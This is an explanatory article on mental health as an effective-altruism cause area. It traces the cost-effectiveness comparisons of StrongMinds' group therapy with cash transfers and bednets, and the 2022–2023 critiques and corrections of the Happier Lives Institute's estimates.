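# Mental health as a cause area in effective altruism

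## The case for mental health as a cause, 2016 to 2020

Effective altruism is a movement of donors and researchers who use evidence and arithmetic to try to find where a given sum of money or year of work does the most good. They usually compare cause areas, meaning broad problems such as malaria or factory farming, before they compare charities. Since 2016 some of them have argued that mental illness, above all depression in poor countries, deserves charitable money alongside malaria prevention and cash transfers. Their argument relies partly on public-health statistics and partly on the more contested idea that donors should judge charities by how people rate their own lives.

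The EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, has a reference entry titled *Mental health (cause area)*. It covers conditions such as depression, anxiety and schizophrenia in anyone, anywhere. Separate entries cover burnout and self-care among effective altruists. The cause has never had a large following in the movement. Effective Mental Health, a group that promotes it, reports that 4% of effective altruists ranked mental health first in 2018 and that it came last among the causes in the movement's 2024 survey.

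### Scale, neglect and tractability

Effective altruists commonly judge a cause by how much harm the problem does, how little money already goes to it, and how much an extra dollar would achieve.

The standard unit of harm is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), one year of full health lost to illness or early death. Epidemiologists give each illness a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (the greatest possible loss) and multiply that weight by the illness's duration in years. Five years with a condition weighted 0.4 count as 2 DALYs, and a death ten years early counts as 10.

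Effective altruists usually write that mental illness causes about 7% of the world's DALYs. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, gives that figure in *Mental Health* (2016), using 2013 data and including drug and alcohol disorders. The World Health Organization's *World mental health today* (2025) counts substance use separately. It attributes 5.2% of DALYs in 2021 to mental disorders, with depression the largest item, and another 1.2% to substance use. *Global Burden and Inequalities in Mental Disorders Across Countries and Territories*, which draws on the closely related Global Burden of Disease study, puts the share for mental disorders at 5.39%, with an uncertainty range from 4.44% to 6.30%. In that study's 2023 edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, only low back pain causes more years of disability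 than depression and anxiety do.

Some researchers think all these figures are too low. The EA Forum entry cites a 2016 paper by Daniel Vigo, Graham Thornicroft and Rifat Atun for the view that the true share is nearly double 7%. Part of the difference arises because the official statistics class suicide as an injury and don't count it in the total for depression.

The figures on neglect are starker. According to the WHO, the median low-income country spends 0.6% of its government health budget on mental health and has just over one mental health worker per 100,000 people, compared with 67 in high-income countries. Worldwide, only 9% of people with major depression get minimally adequate treatment. *Over a billion people living with mental health conditions*, a notice from the WHO's office for the Americas (PAHO), puts mental health spending at as little as $0.04 per person in low-income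 countries and up to $65 in high-income ones. Fewer than a tenth of people with psychosis in low-income countries receive care, compared with more than half in richer countries.

Foreign donors have not made up the difference. Mental health received 0.2% of development assistance for health in 2021. In a 2020 talk, *Identifying the most cost-effective ways to improve mental health*, Synowski and Donaldson compared 85 cents of aid per DALY of mental disorder with $144 per DALY of HIV.

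Neglect matters to a donor because the first money into a field can usually buy the cheapest improvements. But a field can also be neglected because the work is expensive, and Giving What We Can concluded in 2016 that mental illness was generally costly to treat. Advocates responded by proposing task-shifting, which means training lay people to do work that psychiatrists and psychologists do in rich countries. This lowers the cost of treatment and reduces the need for scarce specialists. Software looked even cheaper, but a commenter on an early forum post pointed out that online therapy worked in trials, while nearly everyone who used it outside trials dropped out. In the only two studies the commenter could find of freely available programmes, 0.5% and 1% of users finished the course.

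### Measuring misery

That post was by Michael Plant, a philosopher then writing his doctorate. In *Is effective altruism overlooking human happiness and mental health?*, Plant (2016) complained that the movement had concentrated on people's outward circumstances, such as poverty and malaria, and ignored ways of changing how people think and feel. He partly blamed the DALY, which measures health rather than happiness. Its weights also come from surveys of the public, most of whom have never had the conditions they are judging. Plant argued that people get used to many physical losses but hardly get used to depression, and that they are bad at predicting how well they will adapt to either. If so, the weights make mental illness look milder than it is.

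Plant guessed that mental conditions might be 10 to 18 times worse than people imagine. From this he estimated that mental illness and everyday unhappiness together cause 4 to 72 times as much misery as poverty and malaria combined, though he told readers not to take the estimate too seriously. One sympathetic commenter repeated the factor of ten, then withdrew it when another reader cited a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) that seemed to contradict the claims about adaptation. Plant thought the same analysis broadly supported him, since he cared more about people's moods than about how they judged their lives overall. A year later he added a note saying that the paper contained errors and that it had been unhelpful to set saving lives against improving them. The multiplier is best ignored, but the complaint about who sets the weights does not depend on it.

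The obvious alternative to relying on outsiders' guesses is to ask the people concerned. In *A Happiness Manifesto*, Plant (2018) recommended the survey question "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10, as a suitable though imperfect measure of happiness. A one-point increase on that scale for one person for one year is one wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY. A programme also produces one WELLBY if it raises one person's score by half a point for two years, or ten people's scores by a tenth of a point for one year.

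Researchers testing therapy in poor countries seldom ask that question. They use symptom questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, one of the best known. It has nine questions about the previous two weeks, each scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. Someone troubled by five symptoms nearly every day and by two others on several days scores 17.

To compare trials that use different questionnaires, researchers convert the results into standard deviations (SDs), which measure how spread out the scores in a group are. If PHQ-9 scores have an SD of 6 points and treated women finish 3 points better than untreated ones, the effect is 0.5 SD. If the effect stays that size for a year, each treated woman gains half an SD-year.

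The conversion makes an assumption that is easy to miss. As the Happier Lives Institute's *Psychotherapy* (2021) points out, the PHQ-9 has questions about sleep, appetite, concentration and movement as well as about low mood. If a therapy helped people sleep and did nothing for how they felt, its effect in SDs would still look like a gain in happiness. (The institute is a research group that began work in 2018, with Plant as a founder, and later produced the best-known cost-effectiveness figures for therapy.)

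A more basic worry is that people may use the scale differently. One woman's 6 may be the state her neighbour would call an 8, and nothing in the survey would reveal it. For most purposes this matters less than it seems to, because donors rarely have to compare two individuals, and a large randomised trial spreads generous and grudging scorers about evenly across both groups, so their habits cancel out in the averages. They don't cancel out when scoring habits differ between the groups being compared, for instance if two countries read the scale differently, or if therapy itself changes what a person means by a 6.

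A WELLBY also counts the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 7 to 8. Defenders say that people shown evenly spaced numbers tend to treat the steps between them as equal. This is plausible but hard to check, and it matters a good deal when comparing therapy for very unhappy people with cash for people who are poor but less unhappy.

In the 2016 discussion, Plant himself raised the further difficulty that depression more or less is unhappiness, so a finding that depression lowers happiness scores may be measuring the same thing twice. He conceded that the ideal data would track the moment-to-moment moods of people with different illnesses. He still thought the point favoured his case, because depression, unlike chronic pain, seems to consist largely of bad moods.

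Some people reject the measure because they value other things. Someone long used to hunger may report a tolerable life, but a donor might still want to relieve the hunger. A donor might also value the freedom that money brings. Survey results cannot settle these disagreements about values. Advocates can reply that the alternative also needs a way to compare outcomes. In *Taking Happiness Seriously*, Plant (2023) described the usual method as measuring health and wealth and then trading them off by intuition, which leaves the evaluator to decide how much misery a doubled income is worth.

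### Group therapy in Uganda

Of the treatments, group interpersonal therapy (IPT-G) attracted most of the attention. It is a short course of group sessions on how relationships and life events contribute to depression. Interpersonal therapy dates from the 1970s. According to *A guide to selecting psychological interventions that can be delivered by people*, members of the group version work on four common triggers: grief, disputes with others, changes of role, and isolation. IPT-G is unsuitable for people at high risk of suicide or with psychosis.

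StrongMinds, a charity working in Uganda, trained lay people to run such groups for women with depression. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 12-week course with sessions of about 90 minutes. The leader first builds trust in the group. The members then talk through the problems behind their episodes of depression, and in the last weeks they learn to spot their triggers and rehearse how they will respond.

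The evidence for the method goes back to a randomised trial in rural Uganda that Paul Bolton and colleagues published in 2003. They chose 30 villages, half to study men and half to study women, and randomly assigned villages to receive the therapy or not. The trial enrolled 248 people with depression or symptoms close to it. *Cultural adaptation of psychological interventions for people with mental disorders*, a review of therapy by lay health workers in Africa, reports that each group leader was a local person of the same sex as the group, with two weeks of intensive training, and that the trainers replaced clinical terms with plain words, such as "disagreements" for "disputes". The groups met weekly for 16 weeks.

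Depression scores fell by about 17.5 points in the therapy villages (20.46 among women and 14.43 among men), compared with 3.6 points in the villages without therapy. At the end, 6.5% of the treated participants still met the criteria for major depression, compared with 54.7% of the others.

That is a very large effect. But the outcome was self-reported, and participants knew whether they had been in a group. In the untreated villages, about 94% of participants had met the criteria at the start, so about two in five stopped meeting them without therapy. Comparing only the treated villages before and after would therefore have overstated the therapy's effect by including recoveries that would have happened anyway. Critics later raised this concern, among others, about StrongMinds' own data.

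### The first evaluations

The first evaluators to look at the field were lukewarm. In February 2016 Giving What We Can examined BasicNeeds, a charity that organised medication and self-help groups through local partners in Africa and Asia. Epilepsy accounted for 35% of the people it reached and depression for only 12%. Giving What We Can's *BasicNeeds* (2016) praises the organisation and its advocacy but judges its direct work about a tenth as cost-effective as the top charities. The one available estimate, $727 per DALY averted in Kenya, came from an uncontrolled study by the charity's own staff. Severe malaria can cause epilepsy, and the evaluators estimated that bednets prevented a case for about $25,000. This was comparable to the best epilepsy treatments even before counting the deaths that bednets averted, at one for every $3,461.

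At the end of 2018 Plant compared the effects on life satisfaction of GiveDirectly, which gives unconditional cash to poor households, and StrongMinds, which provides therapy. A study of GiveDirectly suggested a gain of 0.3 points. Plant assumed that this lasted a year and reached all five members of a household, which makes 1.5 point-years for a $750 transfer, or 2 per $1,000. For StrongMinds he estimated 0.8 point-years per woman at a cost of $102, or about 8 per $1,000, four times the figure for cash.

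Plant inferred the 0.8 figure because nobody had measured StrongMinds' effect on life satisfaction. He assumed a gain of 0.2 points that lasted four years, and took the four years from a trial of a different treatment, cognitive behavioural therapy, in patients who were also on antidepressants. He was cautious in one respect, because he counted benefits to the whole family for cash transfers but only to the woman treated for therapy.

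He could not get a stable answer when he compared StrongMinds with bednets, because the value of saving a life depends on the neutral point, the life satisfaction score at which being alive is neither good nor bad for a person. Average life satisfaction in Kenya was 4.4. If the neutral point is 4, sixty more years of life are worth 24 point-years. At $3,500 per life saved, bednets then provide 6.9 point-years per $1,000, slightly less than StrongMinds. If the neutral point is 3, bednets provide about 24 point-years per $1,000, far more than StrongMinds, and if it is 5, saving a life does harm by this measure.

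Founders Pledge's 2019 *Mental health report* gave the cause its first firm recommendation. The organisation, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, searched through more than a hundred mental health charities and chose StrongMinds. It favoured charities that worked in low-income countries, used lay staff and produced evidence. It relied on two randomised trials of IPT-G and StrongMinds' own non-randomised assessment. Its best guess was that StrongMinds prevented the equivalent of one year of severe depression for $248, within a range of $200 to $299.

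Whether that is a good price depends on the dispute about units. The WHO gives its highest weight, 0.78, to acute schizophrenia and a lower one to severe depression, so $248 for preventing a year of severe depression works out to more than $318 per DALY. Plant's 2016 post had put bednets at roughly $100 per DALY, which made them at least three times as cost-effective by the conventional measure. A donor who thought DALYs understated depression by more than that would have reason to prefer StrongMinds. Giving What We Can, which had been unpersuaded in 2016, later added StrongMinds to its recommended charities based on the Founders Pledge evaluation.

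## How the Happier Lives Institute compared therapy with cash and bednets, 2021 to 2022

Founders Pledge had picked StrongMinds using two randomised trials and the charity's own data. *Donating money, buying happiness* (2021), by the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), pooled dozens of studies of therapy and dozens more of cash transfers. HLI concluded that a dollar given to StrongMinds did about 12 times as much good as one given to GiveDirectly.

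### Pooling the trials

HLI's therapy data came from 39 trials with 29,643 participants in low- and middle-income countries. In every trial, either lay people delivered the therapy or the participants met in groups. The cash data came from 45 studies with 116,999 participants. HLI's researchers took most of the therapy trials from existing reviews, spent about ten hours searching, and left out at least 24 studies they knew of, so their review of therapy was not exhaustive.

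None of the therapy trials had measured happiness or life satisfaction, so HLI used scores for depression, anxiety and distress. The cash studies used both such scores and direct questions about wellbeing, and HLI pooled the results. When it used only the direct questions, the estimated benefit of a lump sum rose by 13%, so pooling slightly favoured therapy.

Most reviews of therapy report how much better people are when treatment ends, but a donor also needs to know how long the improvement lasts. HLI estimated this with a meta-regression, a statistical model in which each data point is a trial result, and plotted the size of the effect against the time since therapy ended. The fitted straight line starts at 0.57 SD, falls by about 0.10 SD a year and reaches zero after 5.5 years. The total benefit is the area under the line, about 1.6 SD-years.

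HLI preferred a curve that falls quickly at first and then more slowly. The effect starts at 0.46 SD and keeps 71.5% of its size each year. This curve fitted the data better, and people plausibly forget what they learned in therapy roughly this way. The choice hardly mattered, because the total over 5.5 years was again about 1.6.

A single trial mattered much more. It was one of only two among the 39 that had followed participants for more than two years. Baranov and colleagues went back to mothers in rural Pakistan seven years after therapy and found an effect of 0.14 SD, down from 0.56 at six months. Without that trial, HLI's estimate of the total benefit fell by about half. HLI kept it because it was larger and more careful than most, which is a fair reason. But those mothers had 16 individual sessions around a pregnancy, which is very different from a 12-week group in Uganda.

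The pool also included a Kenyan trial in which Haushofer and colleagues tested both therapy and cash. They found that five individual therapy sessions had essentially no effect a year later (−0.01 SD).

### From therapy in general to StrongMinds

To assess StrongMinds rather than the average programme, HLI combined the pooled trials with evidence on group interpersonal therapy itself. This evidence included the 2003 Ugandan trial by Bolton and colleagues, their much smaller 2007 trial with 31 displaced young people, and Thurman and colleagues' South African trial, whose teenage participants had not been selected for depression. StrongMinds supplied a pilot study and the headline results of a new randomised trial.

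The Happier Lives Institute's *StrongMinds* (2021) gives the weight the researchers put on each source. They chose the weights by judgement, based on each source's relevance and risk of bias.

| Evidence | Effect when therapy ended (SD) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled trials | 0.46 | 30% |
| Pooled trials, adjusted to resemble StrongMinds | 0.80 | 28% |
| StrongMinds' randomised trial | 1.72 | 13% |
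| Bolton and colleagues, 2003 | 1.13 | 13% |
| StrongMinds' pilot | 1.09 | 8% |
| Thurman and colleagues, 2017 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Bolton and colleagues, 2007 | 1.79 | 3% |
| Weighted average | 0.88 | |

The five studies of group interpersonal therapy have 42% of the weight but account for nearly 60% of the 0.88. There are reasons to doubt two of them. StrongMinds' pilot compared women who accepted group therapy with women who turned it down, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. HLI had not yet read the full study behind the 1.72 and called the effect "nearly too good to be true".

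That trial influenced the result less than its size suggests, because its effect also faded unusually fast, with only 37% carrying over from each year to the next. HLI averaged the trials' yearly retention rates in the same way as their effects and got 67%. Leaving the trial out of both averages would lower the starting effect to about 0.75 SD but raise the retention rate to 72%. On HLI's inputs, the total would then be about 1.87 SD-years, compared with the 1.92 it published.

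HLI calculated the 1.92 SD-years by adding up the effect over about five years, taking the effect after *t* years to be 0.88 × 0.67^*t*. The first year accounts for 0.73 SD-years, so more than three-fifths of the total comes after 12 months, when StrongMinds' randomised trial had already stopped.

StrongMinds spent $128 per woman on its core programme in Uganda, or about 15 SD-years per $1,000. But in 2021, because of the pandemic, it was spending 38% of its programme budget on telephone therapy, which cost more per person. Across all its programmes, HLI estimated about 12 SD-years per $1,000. GiveDirectly spent about $1,185 to deliver a $1,000 transfer, which produced 1.09 SD-years, or 0.92 per $1,000 spent. HLI therefore estimated that StrongMinds was roughly 12 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, with a 95% interval from 4 to 24.

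GiveWell, a charity evaluator, rated its top deworming charities as 10 to 20 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, so StrongMinds seemed to be in the same range. HLI said it leaned towards StrongMinds as the better choice for donors, but only weakly, since it had not yet studied deworming itself.

### Counting the family

All these figures covered only the person who received the therapy or the money. Alexander Berger, who led global health and wellbeing at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, objected that this biased the comparison against cash, because families share money. GiveDirectly's recipients reported spending about two-thirds of their transfers on common household goods, whereas only the recipient attends the therapy group.

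HLI had left families out in 2021 because it had found only one study of how therapy affected them. It returned to the problem in early 2022. From eight cash studies it estimated that each other member of the household gained 86% as much as the recipient. For therapy it estimated a household spillover of 53%, using three studies:

- In Uganda, researchers gave group therapy to people caring for children with nodding syndrome, a neurological disease, and measured depression in both the carers and the children.
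- Another team treated depressed mothers of children with psychiatric illnesses and measured the effect on the children.
- The remaining team treated children with post-traumatic stress after road accidents and measured the effect on their parents.

On average, the people treated improved by 0.66 SD and their relatives by 0.35 SD, a spillover of 53%. The 95% interval for the relatives' improvement ran from −0.04 to 0.74, so the data were compatible with no spillover. Each study had recruited families because something bad had happened to a child. The Happier Lives Institute (HLI) acknowledged that this made them unlike most households StrongMinds reached, but could not tell which way it biased the estimate. In 2023 a reader found a coding error in the analysis, and HLI's *Talking through depression* later revised the spillover from 53% to 16%.

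Including families reduced StrongMinds' advantage over cash, as Berger had expected, but only from 12 times to about 9.5 times. The 95% interval for the new estimate was 1.3 to 90.

### Where the 77 comes from

HLI then converted its results into WELLBYs, so that it could compare therapy with programmes that save lives. GiveWell later set out the steps for StrongMinds:

- An initial effect of 0.8 SD, fading over several years, adds up to 1.69 SD-years for the woman treated.
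- She lives with 4.85 other people on average, and each gains 53% as much as she does. The household multiplier is 1 + 0.53 × 4.85, or about 3.6.
- The household as a whole gains 1.69 × 3.57, or about 6 SD-years.
- One SD of life satisfaction is 2.17 points on the 0–10 scale, so 6 SD-years make about 13 WELLBYs.
- At $170 per woman treated, $1,000 buys 77 WELLBYs.

The starting figures are a little lower than the 0.88 and 1.92 for the core programme, and close to the budget-weighted average for all of StrongMinds' programmes in the 2021 analysis. The same conversion gives GiveDirectly 8 WELLBYs per $1,000.

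StrongMinds still had no life satisfaction data, so HLI calculated the 2.17 by averaging the spread of life satisfaction scores in poor countries (2.37 points) and rich ones (1.86), giving more weight to the poor countries. It then assumed that a one-SD improvement in depression meant a one-SD improvement in life satisfaction, but worried that this might not be justified. Its own review of five meta-analyses had found that measures of wellbeing improved by 0.89 SD for each SD of improvement in depression, which would reduce the 77 to about 69.

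The effect on the family matters far more. Of the 13 WELLBYs, fewer than 4 go to the woman who attends the group and more than 9 go to her family. If therapy had no spillover and everything else stayed the same, StrongMinds would produce about 22 WELLBYs per $1,000. That is still 2.7 times as many as cash transfers, but most of the published advantage would be gone. Most of HLI's best-known estimate therefore depended on three studies of unusual families, and the 39 trials and the careful weighting determined only the rest.

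### Comparing therapy with bednets

Plant's 2018 comparison of therapy with bednets gave no stable answer because the result depended on the neutral point. Plant, McGuire and Dupret returned to this problem in *The elephant in the bednet* (2022) when assessing the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which distributes insecticide-treated nets.

They took from GiveWell a cost of $3,000 per death averted and an average age at death of 20. That average is misleading, since 58% of the people who die of malaria are under five and the rest are 46 on average. They expected a person saved at 20 to live to 70 with an average life satisfaction of 4.95. The value of preventing a death, in WELLBYs, is then:

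(4.95 − neutral point) × 50 years

If the neutral point is 0.5, this comes to 222.5 WELLBYs per life saved, or about 74 per $1,000. Plant and his colleagues added 2.4 for sparing families grief and about 4 for higher earnings among people who avoid malaria as children. The total is about 80, slightly more than StrongMinds' 77. If the neutral point is 2, the total is about 56.

Each one-point increase in the neutral point lowers the estimate for bednets by about 17 WELLBYs per $1,000, so the two charities are equally cost-effective at a neutral point of about 0.7. This calculation uses HLI's inputs, but HLI itself said only that bednets are more cost-effective when the neutral point is below 1.

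The neutral point at which StrongMinds and bednets tie also depends on empirical assumptions. HLI put the current life satisfaction of the people AMF serves at about 4 and reached 4.95 by assuming that it would keep rising by 0.04 points a year. If it stayed at 4, bednets would produce 73 WELLBYs per $1,000 even with a neutral point of zero, and StrongMinds would be ahead at every neutral point from zero up. HLI had also cut GiveWell's estimate of bednets' effect on earnings from 17 WELLBYs to about 4, because it thought 17 implausibly large. Using 17 instead would raise the neutral point at which the two tie to about 1.5.

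Little evidence shows where the neutral point is. Some wellbeing researchers put it at 0, which implies that no life can be bad for the person living it. Others use 5, the middle of the scale. Average life satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3, so on that view the average Rwandan would be better off not existing, although 90% of Rwandans say they are happy. Plant and colleagues found three surveys that had tried to measure the neutral point. In a British sample of 75, people said they would prefer death at a score of about 2. A survey of 70 people living in poverty in Ghana and Kenya gave 0.56. Preliminary results from 600 people in the United States, Brazil and China gave 25 on a scale of 0 to 100.

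### How bad is it to die young?

The formula also relies on deprivationism, one position in an old philosophical debate, which holds that death is bad in proportion to the wellbeing the person would otherwise have had. On this view a baby's death is worse than a twenty-year-old's, because the baby loses more years. The view is simple and many people find it natural, but it needs a sharp point at which death starts to be bad. If that point is birth, a death just before birth is not bad at all, but a death just after it is worse than one at any later age.

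The time-relative interest account, which Plant and his colleagues trace to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, avoids the sharp line. It discounts the lost years more when the person who dies is less connected, through memories, desires and character, to the self who would have lived them. An infant is only slightly connected to the adult it would become, so on this account death is less bad for an infant than for a ten-year-old. The discount depends on the age at which the connection is complete. Saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years counts as 65 years if that age is 5, 21 if it is 15 and 12 if it is 25.

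This account also faces an awkward case. Suppose a pregnant woman takes a drug that relieves her illness but causes serious birth defects. If the foetus has almost no interest in its future, she seems to do little wrong, a conclusion few people will accept.

Epicureans deny that death is bad for the person who dies. We usually think that something can harm us only if we experience it, and the dead experience nothing. It is also hard to say when the harm happens, since the person is either still alive or no longer exists. And nobody thinks they were harmed by not existing before they were born. Most people find the conclusion unbelievable, but philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with the argument. An Epicurean can still value bednets because they spare families grief and raise incomes.

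The range of results in the Happier Lives Institute's *The elephant in the bednet* is very wide. In WELLBYs per $1,000:

| | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets, deprivationism | 90 | 6 |
| Bednets, time-relative interest, complete at 5 | 56 | 6 |
| Bednets, time-relative interest, complete at 25 | 44 | 6 |
| Bednets, Epicureanism | 7 | 7 |
| StrongMinds | 77 | 77 |
| GiveDirectly | 8 | 8 |

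Bednets are more cost-effective than StrongMinds only if the donor accepts deprivationism and sets the neutral point very low. Even then, they are at most about 16% more cost-effective. Under the assumptions most favorable to StrongMinds, it is about 12 times more cost-effective than bednets.

Plant and his colleagues at HLI wrote that they did "not advocate for any particular view" and wanted donors to see which assumptions they were making. This position was not quite neutral in its effects. They pointed out that an unsure donor who averages the results, weighted by how likely each view seems, will nearly always favour therapy, because bednets are at best slightly better than therapy and can be much worse. A donor who follows the single view they find most plausible could still choose bednets, and one who splits the money between views would fund both.

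In its 2023 review, GiveWell used deprivationism with a neutral point of 0.5 because it thought it would use these assumptions itself and that they came closest to its existing moral weights, the numbers it uses to trade saved lives against higher incomes. HLI objects that this choice favours saving lives, and in HLI's own table it does.

The choice of 0.5 is easier to defend than the choice of deprivationism. It is close to the result from Ghana and Kenya, the only one of the three surveys that covered poor people in Africa, though a sample of 70 is too small to distinguish 0.5 from the 0.7 at which the ranking changes. Plant and his colleagues noted that GiveWell gives more moral weight to the death of a young child than to the death of an infant, which is closer to the time-relative interest account than to deprivationism. With a neutral point of zero, bednets produce 56 WELLBYs per $1,000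 on the version of the time-relative interest account most favorable to them, well below 77.

Still, GiveWell's philosophical choices only brought the two charities roughly level, with bednets at 80 and StrongMinds at 77. GiveWell later ranked StrongMinds far below bednets because it thought the estimate of 77 was too high.

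## The dispute over StrongMinds, December 2022 to July 2023

### StrongMinds' own figures

The public argument began with StrongMinds' own data. At the end of December 2022, a forum user writing as Simon_M objected to Giving What We Can calling the charity "top-rated" on the basis of the 2019 Founders Pledge report, arguing that nobody had checked it thoroughly enough to justify the label.

In four successive quarterly reports, StrongMinds had reported that its clients' PHQ-9 scores fell by an average of 13 points from before therapy to after it. In the charity's second pilot study, women in therapy improved by only 4.5 points more than women who had none. Founders Pledge had used the 4.5-point figure in its model, but StrongMinds kept publicising the 13-point figure.

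Women without therapy had also reported large improvements. Natural recovery was one possible explanation. Simon_M also suspected that some people had exaggerated their symptoms at the start, because StrongMinds acknowledged that people often wrongly expected it to hand out cash or goods.

StrongMinds had reported that 97% of clients in its first pilot and 99% in its second were free of depression afterwards. But the staff who led the groups had also asked the questions used to assess clients' depression. StrongMinds later blamed the high rates on social desirability bias (people giving the answers they think the questioner wants), lowered its figure to about 85% and brought in outside interviewers. It had not published follow-up data on any later clients, although it had promised in 2017 to follow them up after six or 12 months.

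Matt Lerner, the research director of Founders Pledge, agreed that StrongMinds needed more data before anyone could be as confident in it as GiveWell was in its top charities. But Founders Pledge recommended charities that it expected to beat cash transfers, and a newer, unpublished analysis put StrongMinds at about six times as cost-effective as cash transfers. Lerner thought StrongMinds would still beat them after a very conservative allowance for biased answers. Giving What We Can replied that it relied on evaluators it trusted and saw no strong reason to overrule Founders Pledge. Several commenters wanted Giving What We Can to require a current, public evaluation. This was a fair request, because donors who saw the "top-rated" label could not tell that the standard was beating cash transfers, and could not check the new estimate.

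Joel McGuire, who had carried out HLI's analysis, agreed that StrongMinds' cure rates were too optimistic and said HLI should have pointed this out. His main defence was that HLI had pooled 39 trials and that StrongMinds' own studies made up only 21% of the estimate. The 21% is their share of the weight, but they reported such large effects that they supplied about 35% of HLI's starting effect of 0.88 SD.

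### The missing plots

In the comments on McGuire's reply, Ryan Briggs asked for two standard charts that HLI had left out, and Gregory Lewis drew them from HLI's data.

A forest plot shows each study's estimated effect, with a bar for the uncertainty. If the trials measure roughly the same thing, most of the bars overlap. Many of the bars in HLI's plot did not, and the 2003 Ugandan trial was among the outliers.

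A funnel plot shows each study as a dot, placed further right for a larger effect and higher up for a more precise result. The large trials should sit close together at the top, with the small ones scattered evenly on both sides below. In HLI's therapy data, the small trials skewed heavily to the right, as one would expect from publication bias, when small trials with disappointing results are never published. Results also clustered just past the threshold for statistical significance, which suggests that some researchers had adjusted their analyses until their results crossed it. The cash studies showed neither pattern, so the comparison was biased in favour of therapy.

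A lopsided funnel plot does not prove publication bias, because small trials may treat different patients or deliver better therapy. But the estimated effect depended heavily on how much weight the small trials received. A random-effects average, which gives them fairly heavy weight, was 0.52 SD, while a fixed-effect average, which relies much more on the large trials, was 0.18 SD. When Lewis extended the trend to a hypothetical trial of infinite size, he got between 0.05 and 0.17 SD.

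McGuire conceded that he should have published the charts. He then applied a range of textbook corrections for publication bias to both the therapy and the cash studies, and reported that very few of them changed the comparison dramatically. Lewis found a coding error that had distorted two of the methods. He also objected to the baseline McGuire used to measure the effect of the corrections. In one test, switching to a fixed-effect average cut the therapy effect from 0.5 to 0.2, and a further correction took it to 0.19. McGuire counted only the second step, a fall of 5%, rather than the full fall of more than 60%.

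With the code fixed, McGuire's tests found StrongMinds to be about 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers on average, down from 9.4. With Lewis's baseline, a fixed-effect average, the figure was about 6. McGuire was unsure about that baseline because it assumes that every trial estimates the same true effect, which was clearly not the case. Briggs and Lewis thought it was still the less biased choice when small trials looked unreliable. McGuire's own rough guess was that HLI would soften its recommendation if StrongMinds fell below 7 times cash, and withdraw it if StrongMinds fell below 1.

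Lewis also tested HLI's cost-effectiveness calculator by setting the effect of all the pooled trials to zero. The calculator still rated StrongMinds as about 7 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, because the five studies of group interpersonal therapy supplied nearly 60% of the starting effect, and 60% of HLI's original estimate of 12 times is about 7. This is a poor way to weigh evidence, since if dozens of trials had found that therapy did nothing, it would be sensible to doubt the few studies that found very large effects. McGuire agreed that he would throw the analysis away in that case, and planned to give StrongMinds' own studies less weight in the next version.

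### Spillovers and the wrong sign

The next objection concerned the family members, who received most of the benefit in HLI's estimate. James Snowden, who had drafted the first version of the Founders Pledge mental health report in 2017, worked at Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity. He examined the three studies behind the 53% household spillover.

In the two studies that treated carers of ill children, the researchers had designed or adapted the therapy partly to help those children, and they measured its effect on the one child in each family most likely to benefit. HLI had applied the result to everyone else in the household. StrongMinds' groups had no such focus, and a woman's husband or mother-in-law may gain much less from her therapy than a sick child who depends on her.

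In the road-accident study, HLI had recorded an improvement among the parents of the treated children. Snowden looked up the original table and found that these parents had done worse than those in the comparison group.

McGuire confirmed that he had entered the result with the wrong sign. Correcting the error reduced the estimated spillover from 53% to 38% and StrongMinds' estimated cost-effectiveness from 9.5 to 7.5 times that of cash transfers. The estimate fell from 77 to 62 WELLBYs per $1,000.

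Snowden guessed that the true spillover was between 5% and 25%, which would make StrongMinds 3 to 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers. McGuire accepted that the studies deserved less weight but did not know what should replace them. His quick review of surveys that track relatives' mental health suggested about 20%. He suspected that such surveys understated the effect in poor countries, where families live closer together, and he thought a mother's mental health mattered especially to her children. Neither had a trial that measured the families of women in ordinary group therapy.

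### GiveWell's estimate

GiveWell published its assessment in March 2023. After a brief review of its own, it accepted HLI's starting effect of 0.8 SD but changed almost everything else in HLI's analysis.

| | HLI | GiveWell's best guess | Pessimistic | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social desirability bias | – | × 0.8 | × 0.7 | × 0.9 |
| Further publication bias | – | × 0.85 | × 0.75 | × 0.9 |
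| Weaker effect at scale | – | × 0.75 | × 0.7 | × 0.85 |
| Duration multiplier | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Household size | 5.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Household spillover | 53% | 15% | 5% | 25% |
| Life satisfaction points per SD | 2.17 | 1.56 | 1.22 | 1.95 |
| Cost per woman treated | $170 | $105 | $130 | $90 |
| WELLBYs per $1,000 | 77 | 17 | 3 | 57 |

The best guess works out as follows:

- The woman treated gains 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.75 × 1.7, or about 0.69 SD-years.
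- She lives with 4.3 other people, who each gain 15% as much, so the household multiplier is about 1.6 (1.645 before rounding). The household gains 1.14 SD-years.
- At 1.56 life satisfaction points per SD, this is about 1.8 WELLBYs.
- At $105 per woman, $1,000 buys 17 WELLBYs.

That made StrongMinds 2.3 times as cost-effective as cash. GiveWell expected additional donations to its top charities to produce 70 WELLBYs per $1,000, so it estimated that StrongMinds was about a quarter as cost-effective as those charities, with a range of 5% to 80%. When GiveWell used DALYs instead of life satisfaction, it got about a fifth. The choice of unit therefore explained little of GiveWell's disagreement with HLI.

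The Happier Lives Institute's (HLI's) *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023) compared the two organisations' estimates of the benefit per woman treated, excluding costs. GiveWell's estimate of 1.8 WELLBYs was 83% below HLI's corrected figure of 10.5. HLI judged that the evidence clearly supported only 5% of this discount. It considered another 45% plausible but of uncertain size, disagreed with 35%, which concerned spillovers, and found no support for the remaining 15%, which concerned how long the benefits last.

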